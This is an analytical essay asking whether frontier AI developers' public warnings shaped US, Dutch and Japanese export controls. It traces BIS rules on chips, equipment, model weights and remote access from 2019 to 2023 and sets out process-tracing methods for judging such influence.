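# Do AI Developers' Warnings About Frontier Models Shape Government Export Controls?

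## What do AI export controls cover, and what counts as a developer's warning?

An export control is a law or order that requires a government's permission before a product, software or technical knowledge is sent abroad or shared with foreigners. The United States has long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to hold back China's military. In June 2026 it applied them to two AI models that the American company Anthropic already had on the market.

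Over the same years, Anthropic and other developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) have said publicly that such systems could do grave harm, and some have asked governments to restrict exports. These warnings may have led to some of the controls, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Washington had its own reasons for imposing controls, and chipmakers opposed them. "Export control" and "warning" also each cover several different things.

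### Who decides

Congress holds the constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated much of its control of exports to the executive branch (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The main statute for dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under this act. The regulations include a long list of items, each with a code and a reason for control. When an exporter applies for a licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through three interagency committees, and a member of the highest one can take it to the President.

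In practice, the big chip decisions of 2026 came from above BIS. In January, BIS eased its policy on the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presents the change as following an announcement by President Trump the month before. When BIS tightened the chip rules again in November, it stated in its *News and Updates* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Anyone who looks for the effect of a warning only among BIS officials may therefore miss it.

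Congress has kept some power over export controls. It can require BIS to explain its licensing, and a law enacted in August 2025 makes BIS report to Congress every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025). It can also legislate controls directly, often by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put three chip measures into that bill. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to keep a similar measure out.

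### The legal tools

A general rule changes the regulations for every exporter. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used interim final rules, which take effect before the public is invited to comment. Companies complained about this after the first chip rule of October 2022, and BIS answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. The same document addresses 43 public comments on 78 topics. Rules of this kind therefore come with published reasons, although these may not be the reasons that motivated officials.

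Most controls require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports outright. The outcome then depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies. BIS will nearly always refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve one under "case-by-case" review. The January 2026 decision on the H200 switched the chip from the first policy to the second for exporters that met certain security, testing and production conditions. Those exporters still needed a licence.

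BIS can also restrict specific buyers rather than products. Its Entity List names foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) records that BIS announced 140 additions to the list and two new chip rules on one day in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it suspended that extension less than two months later because of trade talks with China, and has since prolonged the pause. The episode had nothing to do with what any AI developer said, and it shows that Washington also uses export controls to bargain over other matters.

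Is-informed letters are the least visible tool. In these letters, BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a general rule. Lawyers describe the grounds for these letters differently. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) ties them to weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says they can also rest on an unacceptable risk of diversion or of other conduct against US security and foreign policy interests. BIS's practice supports the wider reading. It used letters to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the limits then in force. HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach* explains that BIS relied on a provision about advanced computing. Nvidia reported that it could not ship H20s worth $2.5 billion.

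The government does not publish these letters, and Just Security notes that they often come before a broader public rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was probably such a letter. This makes influence harder to trace, because the fastest and most targeted decisions have the least public documentation.

Export controls can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences in 2019, about 4% of all the licences it reviewed that year. About 44% of the deemed-export licences concerned Chinese nationals.

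### Chips, equipment, weights and remote access

A government might control chips because frontier AI needs enormous computing power, and chips are physical goods that it can count and stop. BIS argued in 2023 that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. To decide which chips matter it uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

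TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, and this is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the larger number being multiplied. TPP is the total for all the processing units on the chip, at whichever bit length gives the highest value. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. The easier policy of January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, a range that Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves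 the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes as rather narrowly tailored to the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD.

The case for controlling chipmaking equipment is that a country that cannot buy chips may learn to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said its rules aim to limit both the purchase and the manufacture of chips. Equipment controls hurt different companies than chip controls do, including the Dutch firm ASML, which expected to get about a fifth of its 2026 revenue from China.

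Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A government might control them because anyone who obtains a copy, and has enough computing power to run it, can use the model without paying to train it. In January 2025, BIS's "AI Diffusion Rule" created a control on the weights of "closed" models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The control was meant to keep advanced models away from malicious actors, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

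Remote access is the use of chips or models over a network. Without controls on it, a customer can rent abroad what it is not allowed to buy. For nearly twenty years cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, and BIS still took that view in January 2026, when the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let it regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had not become law by late November. Meanwhile, BIS addressed remote access indirectly, by controlling chips according to who uses them rather than where they are. Its November rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of 2,500 chips at the old 4,800 threshold or about 570 at the 21,000 ceiling.

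Remote access to a model is harder to fit into the law. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the regulations already cover software and code, but were written for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. When a model in Virginia answers a foreign user's question, the export could be the weights (which never moved), the computation or the capability itself.

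TPP and the 10<sup>26</sup> figure both measure computation, not danger. A developer's discovery that its model can help someone break into computers doesn't imply any particular chip threshold, so a warning about it leads less directly to a chip rule than to an order against that model.

### What companies say

Public statements by developers come in at least four kinds, and people on every side of this debate run them together.

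The broadest kind of warning is a forecast of catastrophic risk. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not name a model, give a date or call for a specific law.

A capability report concerns a named model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying the model can provide such help, though people often drop the distinction when they repeat it. Even so, officials can act on a statement like this in a way they cannot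 act on a forecast.

Incident reports describe what someone has already done. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of breaking its rules to copy its models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes the dispute. Such an accusation is mainly about copying, and it counts as a warning here only if it also implies that the copied abilities are dangerous.

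The last kind of warning is advocacy, a request for a particular policy. Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule and asked the government to tighten it, with a lower export threshold for the middle tier of countries and more money for enforcement, as Thubron recounts in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like...*. The kinds can be hard to tell apart. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened selling H200s to China to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons. He used the language of catastrophe, but he was arguing against a sales policy, not reporting what any model can do.

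Here, a "warning" means a public statement that a developer's own or similar models have, or may soon have, dangerous capabilities. Forecasts and capability reports qualify, while advocacy may or may not rest on a warning. How much weight officials should give a capability report depends on the standard they apply. Hoefer distinguishes a test of incremental risk, under which a model needs control only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, from a capability test, under which having a sensitive ability is enough. Under the capability test, a developer's candid report about its own model could nearly settle whether that model needs control. Under the incremental test, officials would also need to know what everyone else's models can do, which they can rarely learn from the report alone.

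### Who gains from a chip control

When BIS refuses an export licence, Nvidia loses a sale. Even with its best products shut out of China, it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. A refusal doesn't directly hurt American AI developers, which buy chips, and it may help them, because their Chinese competitors get less computing power and more chips may be left for American customers. In 2025, Nvidia fought the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before any sale to China. The Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

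Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". In an April 2026 interview covered in NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*, Huang argued that China already has the computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, so withholding chips achieves little. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument because Nvidia sells chips. The government has listened to both men. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, reports that Huang challenged Amodei's warnings at the White House and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". BIS used that term in its November rule.

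These interests do not line up perfectly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic backed, covered Nvidia's chips but also closed model weights, which Anthropic itself produces. When the government restricts a model instead of a chip, the developer loses customers. Developers are also divided. Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, blame Anthropic for steering the administration towards closed models, which Amodei denies.

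The question is whether developers' warnings, as distinct from their lobbying, changed a government's decision on whether to impose a control, when, in what form or against whom. Decisions to loosen controls count too, since a warning that failed to keep the H200 out of China is also evidence. A warning could matter a good deal without changing whether a control was imposed. Officials who already meant to restrict frontier models might act months earlier because a capability report alarmed them, or send a private letter instead of drafting a rule. They might also restrict the company that published the report but not a competitor that had kept quiet about a similar model.

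## How could one tell whether a warning changed a decision?

A warning changed a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. Social scientists call this imagined alternative the counterfactual. For each export control, the question is whether the government would have imposed it at the same time, in the same form and against the same company if the developer had not issued a warning.

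Political scientists who study lobbying usually define influence in a similar way. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) treats it as a causal link between what a group wants and what the government does. That definition needs a small change here, because a company may not want what its warning brings about. If a developer publishes an alarming test result and the government responds with export controls that cut off its foreign customers, the developer has influenced policy even though it didn't want that outcome.

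When a government loosens controls, the test is whether officials would have gone further or moved sooner without the warnings. Dür points out that a group on the losing side may still have prevented an outcome it would have liked even less. So a chip sale that goes ahead despite warnings doesn't show that the warnings had no effect, particularly if the government attached conditions to the sale.

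### Four routes from a warning to a control

A warning may simply get a subject onto officials' agenda. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested something close to this by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28% relative to the control group, measured by clicks on links and by registration and attendance at a webinar. Stories can therefore win attention about as well as expert information. But the study measured engagement rather than policy decisions, and state legislators don't run export controls. If a warning put a new subject on the agenda in Washington, there should be hearings, briefings or staff assignments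 on that subject, and earlier documents shouldn't mention it. Dür notes that a group that shaped a proposal at the start has no need to lobby later, so researchers who look only at the final stage may conclude that it had no influence.

A warning may also give officials new facts, since a developer usually sees its own test results first. If officials acted on those facts, the control should match them. A restriction on the model the company described would be stronger evidence than a new threshold for chip performance, and an internal memo that relied on the company's tests would be stronger still. But government testers or intelligence agencies may have found the same thing independently, in which case the company's report was accurate but made no difference.

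Sometimes officials have already decided and use a company's words to justify the decision. The order of events shows this when the draft control predates the warning and the quotation appears only in the public announcement. Such a warning fails the counterfactual test, unless quoting it made the control harder to resist. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, argues that companies struggle to oppose a rule in public once politicians have successfully presented it as essential to national security. The evidence comes from the fight over a 2018 US law on screening foreign investment, in which firms either stayed out or worked quietly through trade associations. Nvidia, by contrast, openly fought chip restrictions in 2025 and won. This may still be consistent with the theory, which predicts that firms are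 weakest when they also can't tell what a rule will cost them, because Nvidia can count its lost sales.

The remaining route, direct advocacy, leaves the most written records, such as submissions, lobbying disclosures and records of meetings. Anthropic, for example, asked for a tighter AI Diffusion Rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also wanted to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20, while Google opposed the rule altogether. BIS later stopped H20 sales, but a match between request and outcome is weak evidence of influence because officials may have had their own reasons. A rule containing an unusual detail that only one company had requested would be stronger evidence. Even then, the request might have succeeded without a warning.

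### What research on corporate influence has measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and "information management" in 9. Information management mostly meant withholding facts about models, which is nearly the opposite of giving a candid warning. Most interviewees worried that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, and some described companies citing competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

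The interviews are evidence of what well-informed people believe. Dür calls this "attributed influence" and warns that experts may repeat received opinion, for instance that big companies are powerful. Seventeen interviews also can't distinguish between policy areas, and these took place before most of the decisions at issue.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, individuals and others had sent to federal agencies in 40 proceedings on AI. For comments of the same length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The study does not show what officials did with the comments.

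Tran and colleagues report an analysis by a researcher named Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, which Love attributes to their building a record they can defend in court. A rule that quotes a developer might therefore have been the same without the developer's comment. Commenters have even less opportunity to influence export controls, because BIS often imposes them before hearing from commenters.

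Two studies examine the arguments that companies make in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles from around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances of what they regard as corporate capture, and claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Both studies help explain how companies frame the debate, but neither traces an argument's effect on a decision about exports.

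Lobbying is easier to count. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, or 26% of the total, up from 11% in 2022. This includes anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, even if they worked mostly on other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million, with some of the biggest increases coming from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures measure effort rather than influence, since a company may spend heavily because it is losing, or very little because officials already agree with it.

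Leung (2023), in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, comes closest to the subject of export controls. Leung compared how the 30 largest American chip companies discussed China and export controls in their financial reports, and found that companies with factories in the United States wrote less pessimistically than those that only design chips. But Leung studied how controls affect companies, which is the reverse of the question here. None of this research measures whether a developer's warning changed an export control, and to find that out one has to follow particular decisions.

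### Following a single decision

In process tracing, a method from political science, the researcher looks for each step between a supposed cause and its outcome. For a warning, those steps are what the company said, which officials heard it, how they responded, and what changed in the text of the control.

A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is right, so an explanation that fails the test is ruled out (Bennett 2014, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*). If a warning changed a decision, the people who made the decision must have known of the warning beforehand. If they signed the order on Monday and the company published its warning on Tuesday, the publication can't have caused the order, although a private briefing the week before might have. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the warning changed the decision, since officials know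 of many things that don't change their minds.

A "smoking gun" is evidence that is hard to explain any other way, such as a memo recording that officials dropped one plan for another because of a company's test results. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, finding such evidence strongly supports an explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

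Timing mostly serves as a hoop test, which can rule out a warning's influence but cannot confirm it. The US government has issued or revised chip rules at least six times since October 2022, and developers have been publishing warnings since at least 2023, so almost any recent control will have come within months of some warning. A real jump in what models can do might also lead a developer to issue a warning and, separately, lead officials to act on their own tests. Or the developer might issue a warning because it has heard that a rule is coming.

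Asking the people involved is of limited use. Dür observes that lobbyists and officials both have reasons to misstate influence, and that a group may exaggerate an opponent's power to provoke a backlash. Nvidia has a motive to overstate Anthropic's part in chip controls, and Anthropic has a motive to play down its part in any control that critics call self-serving. Officials generally prefer to present their decisions as their own.

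How far a piece of evidence should move anyone depends on how much likelier it is if the warning mattered than if it didn't. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give guidelines for making this reasoning explicit with probabilities. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the warning mattered ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not)

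Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a warning mattered start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An official then quotes the company's words in a speech. Officials might do this 60% of the time when the warning mattered and 30% of the time when it didn't, because a ready-made quotation is useful either way. The quotation is twice as likely if the warning mattered (0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2), so the odds double to 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 33%.

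Now suppose that, instead of the speech, someone finds a private record that describes officials changing course because of the warning. Such records are seldom found, so the chance of finding one might be 30% even if the warning mattered. If the warning didn't matter, the chance might be 3%, allowing for a misleading or self-serving note. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.03 = 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 4 and the probability to 71%. With both the speech and the record, one could multiply the odds by 20, but only if the two were independent. If the speechwriter had copied the quotation from the record, the speech would add little evidence.

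With the same numbers, the chance of finding no private record is 70% if the warning mattered and 97% if it didn't. That ratio of about 0.72 lowers the probability that the warning mattered from 20% to 15%. If secrecy made private records ten times less likely to surface in either case, finding one would still multiply the odds by 10, but finding none would leave the probability at just under 20%. So for an is-informed letter, the lack of a public paper trail is hardly evidence that the warning didn't matter.

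Nobody has measured these probabilities for real export decisions. A reader who thinks officials quote companies only when persuaded would choose a higher ratio for the speech, but Love's finding about public comments suggests a low one.

### What the other explanations predict

The denominator of each ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the warning didn't matter, which depends on what else could have produced the decision. Six other explanations recur in arguments about AI export controls.

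| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security planning | Drafts older than the warning; military reasons; a focus on China rather than on any one developer | An abrupt change of plan after a company's disclosure |
| Chipmaker lobbying | Looser chip rules, delays, or exemptions for particular chips | Tighter chip rules in spite of heavy lobbying |
| Developers' commercial interest | Rules that burden competitors and spare the companies that asked for them | A control that costs the developer customers and that it opposes |
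| Political retaliation | An earlier quarrel; a control on one company but not on its peers; relief once the quarrel ends | The same treatment for every comparable model |
| Trade bargaining | Changes that follow negotiations and summits; suspensions in return for concessions | A control that stays put while talks swing back and forth |
| Scandal | Quick action after an exposure, aimed at the company or loophole exposed | A nearly finished draft from before the exposure |

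Security planning is the explanation with the longest written record. BIS gave military reasons for its chip rules from the start, in the October 2022 press release that Leung quotes. If a later rule gives the same reasons, a developer's warning isn't needed to explain it.

Chipmaker lobbying can explain why a control was weak or late, but it can't easily explain why the government would restrict a model. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, argues in *Export Control* that excessive and unilateral restrictions hold American companies back against foreign competitors who don't face them. Leung's results imply that companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, should lobby hardest.

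Developers' commercial interest is harder to identify because developers want different things, as Anthropic and Google did in 2025. A commercial motive also does not make a warning false or ineffective, since a company can believe what it says and still profit from the rule that follows.

Several of these explanations can be true of one decision. Officials who were already angry with a company might use its warning as an excuse to punish it, and the decision would then have depended on both the quarrel and the warning. The most useful comparison is with a competitor that has a similar model and has said little about its dangers. If officials restrict both models, they were probably responding to the models' capability. If they restrict only the one whose developer spoke up, the warning and the quarrel both remain possible causes, and it would help to know how the same officials treated a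 candid company they liked.

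## Did warnings play a part in the first AI controls, from 2019 to 2023?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). This was probably the first widely noticed case of a developer withholding a language model because it might be dangerous.

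No export control followed. OpenAI spent the rest of 2019 relaxing its own restriction through what it called a "staged release". MIT Technology Review reported that the version published in February was 8% of the full model's size and a later one about a quarter. Meanwhile, outside research partners studied what the full model could do. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI then reported that it had found no malicious use of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November.

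Officials had little reason to step in. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-2 from everyone, including foreigners. Once anyone could download it, the export regulations would generally no longer have applied, since they exempt most publicly available software. The five reproductions also meant that a licence requirement for OpenAI's copy would have achieved little. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that officials ignore warnings, because they may have had no useful way to act on this one.

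In January 2020, eleven months after OpenAI's announcement, BIS began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software anywhere except Canada. The definition was narrow. It covered only software for training a particular type of neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and the software had to have several listed features, including a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects such as vehicles and houses (Cooley, *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis*, 2020). BIS said such software might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage" (quoted in Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021).

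Lawyers disagreed about where this rule came from. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First Emerging Technology Control* (2020) connects it to BIS's November 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies, issued three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), saw no direct tie to that effort. Neither account involves OpenAI. BIS's 2018 list of candidate technologies included natural language processing, GPT-2's field, so officials had an opportunity to control text models but chose imagery software.

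### The chip rule of October 2022

The rule of 7 October 2022 went much further. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later renamed TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, met both conditions. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most licence applications. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips.

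BIS explained its reasons at length. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. It also cited a 2021 American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Throughout, BIS treated AI as a tool of the Chinese state. It cited no AI developer among its reasons and did not raise the possibility that a model might be dangerous no matter who used it.

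Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out the policy behind the rule three weeks earlier. The United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said that year's sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as stop it from acquiring technology. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) interprets the October rules as the approach Sullivan had previewed.

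A week before the rule came out, Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, described how the administration chose what to restrict (transcript of Brookings' *Global China*, 2022). Officials looked for technologies that other countries would struggle to develop themselves, and chipmaking machines were the clearest example because they are so hard to copy. Chhabra listed the most important computing technologies as microelectronics, some quantum technologies and, "to some degree", applications of AI. Officials were judging how hard a technology would be for China to replace, not how dangerous an AI model might be.

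These ideas had been around Washington for some time. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, recommended in its final report of March 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and work with allies to restrict equipment sales. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Chhabra had worked, had made a similar case for equipment controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to the commission's summit that July, Sullivan (2021) spoke of surveillance systems and of rivals who dominate technology supply chains. By September 2022 he had gone further than the commission, since the policy he was abandoning was roughly its two-generation lead.

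People from the technology industry probably helped to shape the rule, but by arguing that the United States could fall behind, rather than that their own models were dangerous. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Google sat on it. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech and published a report for the occasion. VOA described the report's "grim vision" of a future in which the American military has lost its technological lead over China.

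The best-known warnings came too late to influence the October 2022 rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks after it, and the extinction-risk statement came nearly eight months after it. Earlier, less public contacts are harder to rule out. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan recalled that demonstrations of AI had "definitely made an impression" on him from early in his time as national security adviser, which began in January 2021. He may have seen some of them before the rule, though he didn't say who gave them or what they showed. The 600-gigabyte condition is another hint that somebody had large models in mind, because companies train such models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But supercomputers for weapons research link their chips in much the same way, and BIS wrote about those at length.

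Sullivan's own account suggests that developers' warnings did not motivate the controls. He described the "original impetus" as not giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage, and said that language models affected the calculation later. He was recalling this nearly three years afterwards and had a policy to defend, but his account agrees with what he, Chhabra and BIS were saying in autumn 2022.

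### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The October 2022 rule's equipment controls left a gap. American companies make many of the machines a chip plant needs, but the Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms compete with the Americans in much of the rest. In the Brookings conversation, Chhabra had said it made no sense to restrict a product if a company in another country would take over the sales, so joint controls were crucial.

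The US government spent the following months seeking export controls from Japan and the Netherlands, and reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023. Japan announced export licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March and applied them from 23 July. The Dutch government published export rules for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines in June, and the rules took effect in September.

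American pressure looks like the main cause of these controls, although both governments presented them as their own decisions and neither named China as the target. US officials had been pressing the Dutch government over ASML's most advanced machines for several years, and in 2023 both allies acted after Washington had restricted its own companies and asked them to do the same. The controls also covered the equipment that Washington needed its allies to restrict. The Dutch trade minister did give reasons that a European government might well hold independently, such as keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons and avoiding dependence on other countries.

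Developers' warnings seem unlikely to have played much part here. The January understanding came before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before any of that year's prominent statements about risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Senator Josh Hawley discussed bottlenecks in chip manufacturing at a Senate hearing on 25 July (Gibson Dunn, 2023), two days after Japan's controls took effect.

### What changed in October 2023

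By the time BIS revised the chip rule on 17 October 2023, officials had heard much more from developers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee in May that the technology could "go quite wrong" and had proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. The extinction-risk statement followed two weeks later, and Amodei (2023) testified before the same subcommittee in July (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). All three came early enough to have influenced the revision, but Altman's proposal was for domestic licensing and the statement contained no specific policy proposal.

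Amodei came closer to the subject of export controls. He said Anthropic had found in a six-month study that existing models could fill in some, but not all, of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in the rest within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large attacks. In the *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI*, he also tells the senators that Anthropic had already privately briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting".

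Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) describes as running from semiconductors to the finished models. He wanted this partly to help the United States keep its lead. Sullivan had made the same argument ten months earlier, and the chip controls had been in force for nine months, so the government may have influenced the company on this point rather than the other way around.

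Comparing the two rules shows what there is for a warning to explain.

| Subject | October 2022 | October 2023 | Reason BIS gave for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful data-centre chips | Score of 4,800 and data exchange of 600 gigabytes a second | TPP of 4,800 alone | Chips outside the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models |
| Smaller data-centre chips | Below the threshold | Controlled from a TPP of 1,600 if performance is high for the chip's area | Buyers could combine many small chips |
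| Destinations | China | Also other countries of security concern, with easier review for most | Diversion through third countries |
| Chinese companies abroad | Mostly outside the chip control | Licence needed wherever the company operates | Purchases through foreign subsidiaries, and use of data centres outside China |
| Renting computing power | Not covered | Not covered, but BIS asks for proposals | Customers might train large models with dangerous abilities |

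The main threshold changed because of how Nvidia responded to the first rule. In November 2022 the company began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with its data transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 still scored 4,992, but it met only one of the two conditions, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia did the same with the H800, a version of the newer H100 that scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

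BIS closed this gap by removing the data-exchange condition, as the National Law Review notes, and both chips then needed a licence. Any official who wanted the 2022 rule to work would have made that change, with or without a warning from Anthropic. BIS had also planned for revision from the start. In the first rule, it asked whether a broader control was warranted, and it then worked on the thresholds with its technical advisory committees.

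BIS also wanted to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 threshold by linking many small chips that each stayed below it. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 fell under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92, which meant an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. For somewhat less dense chips, exporters to China could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

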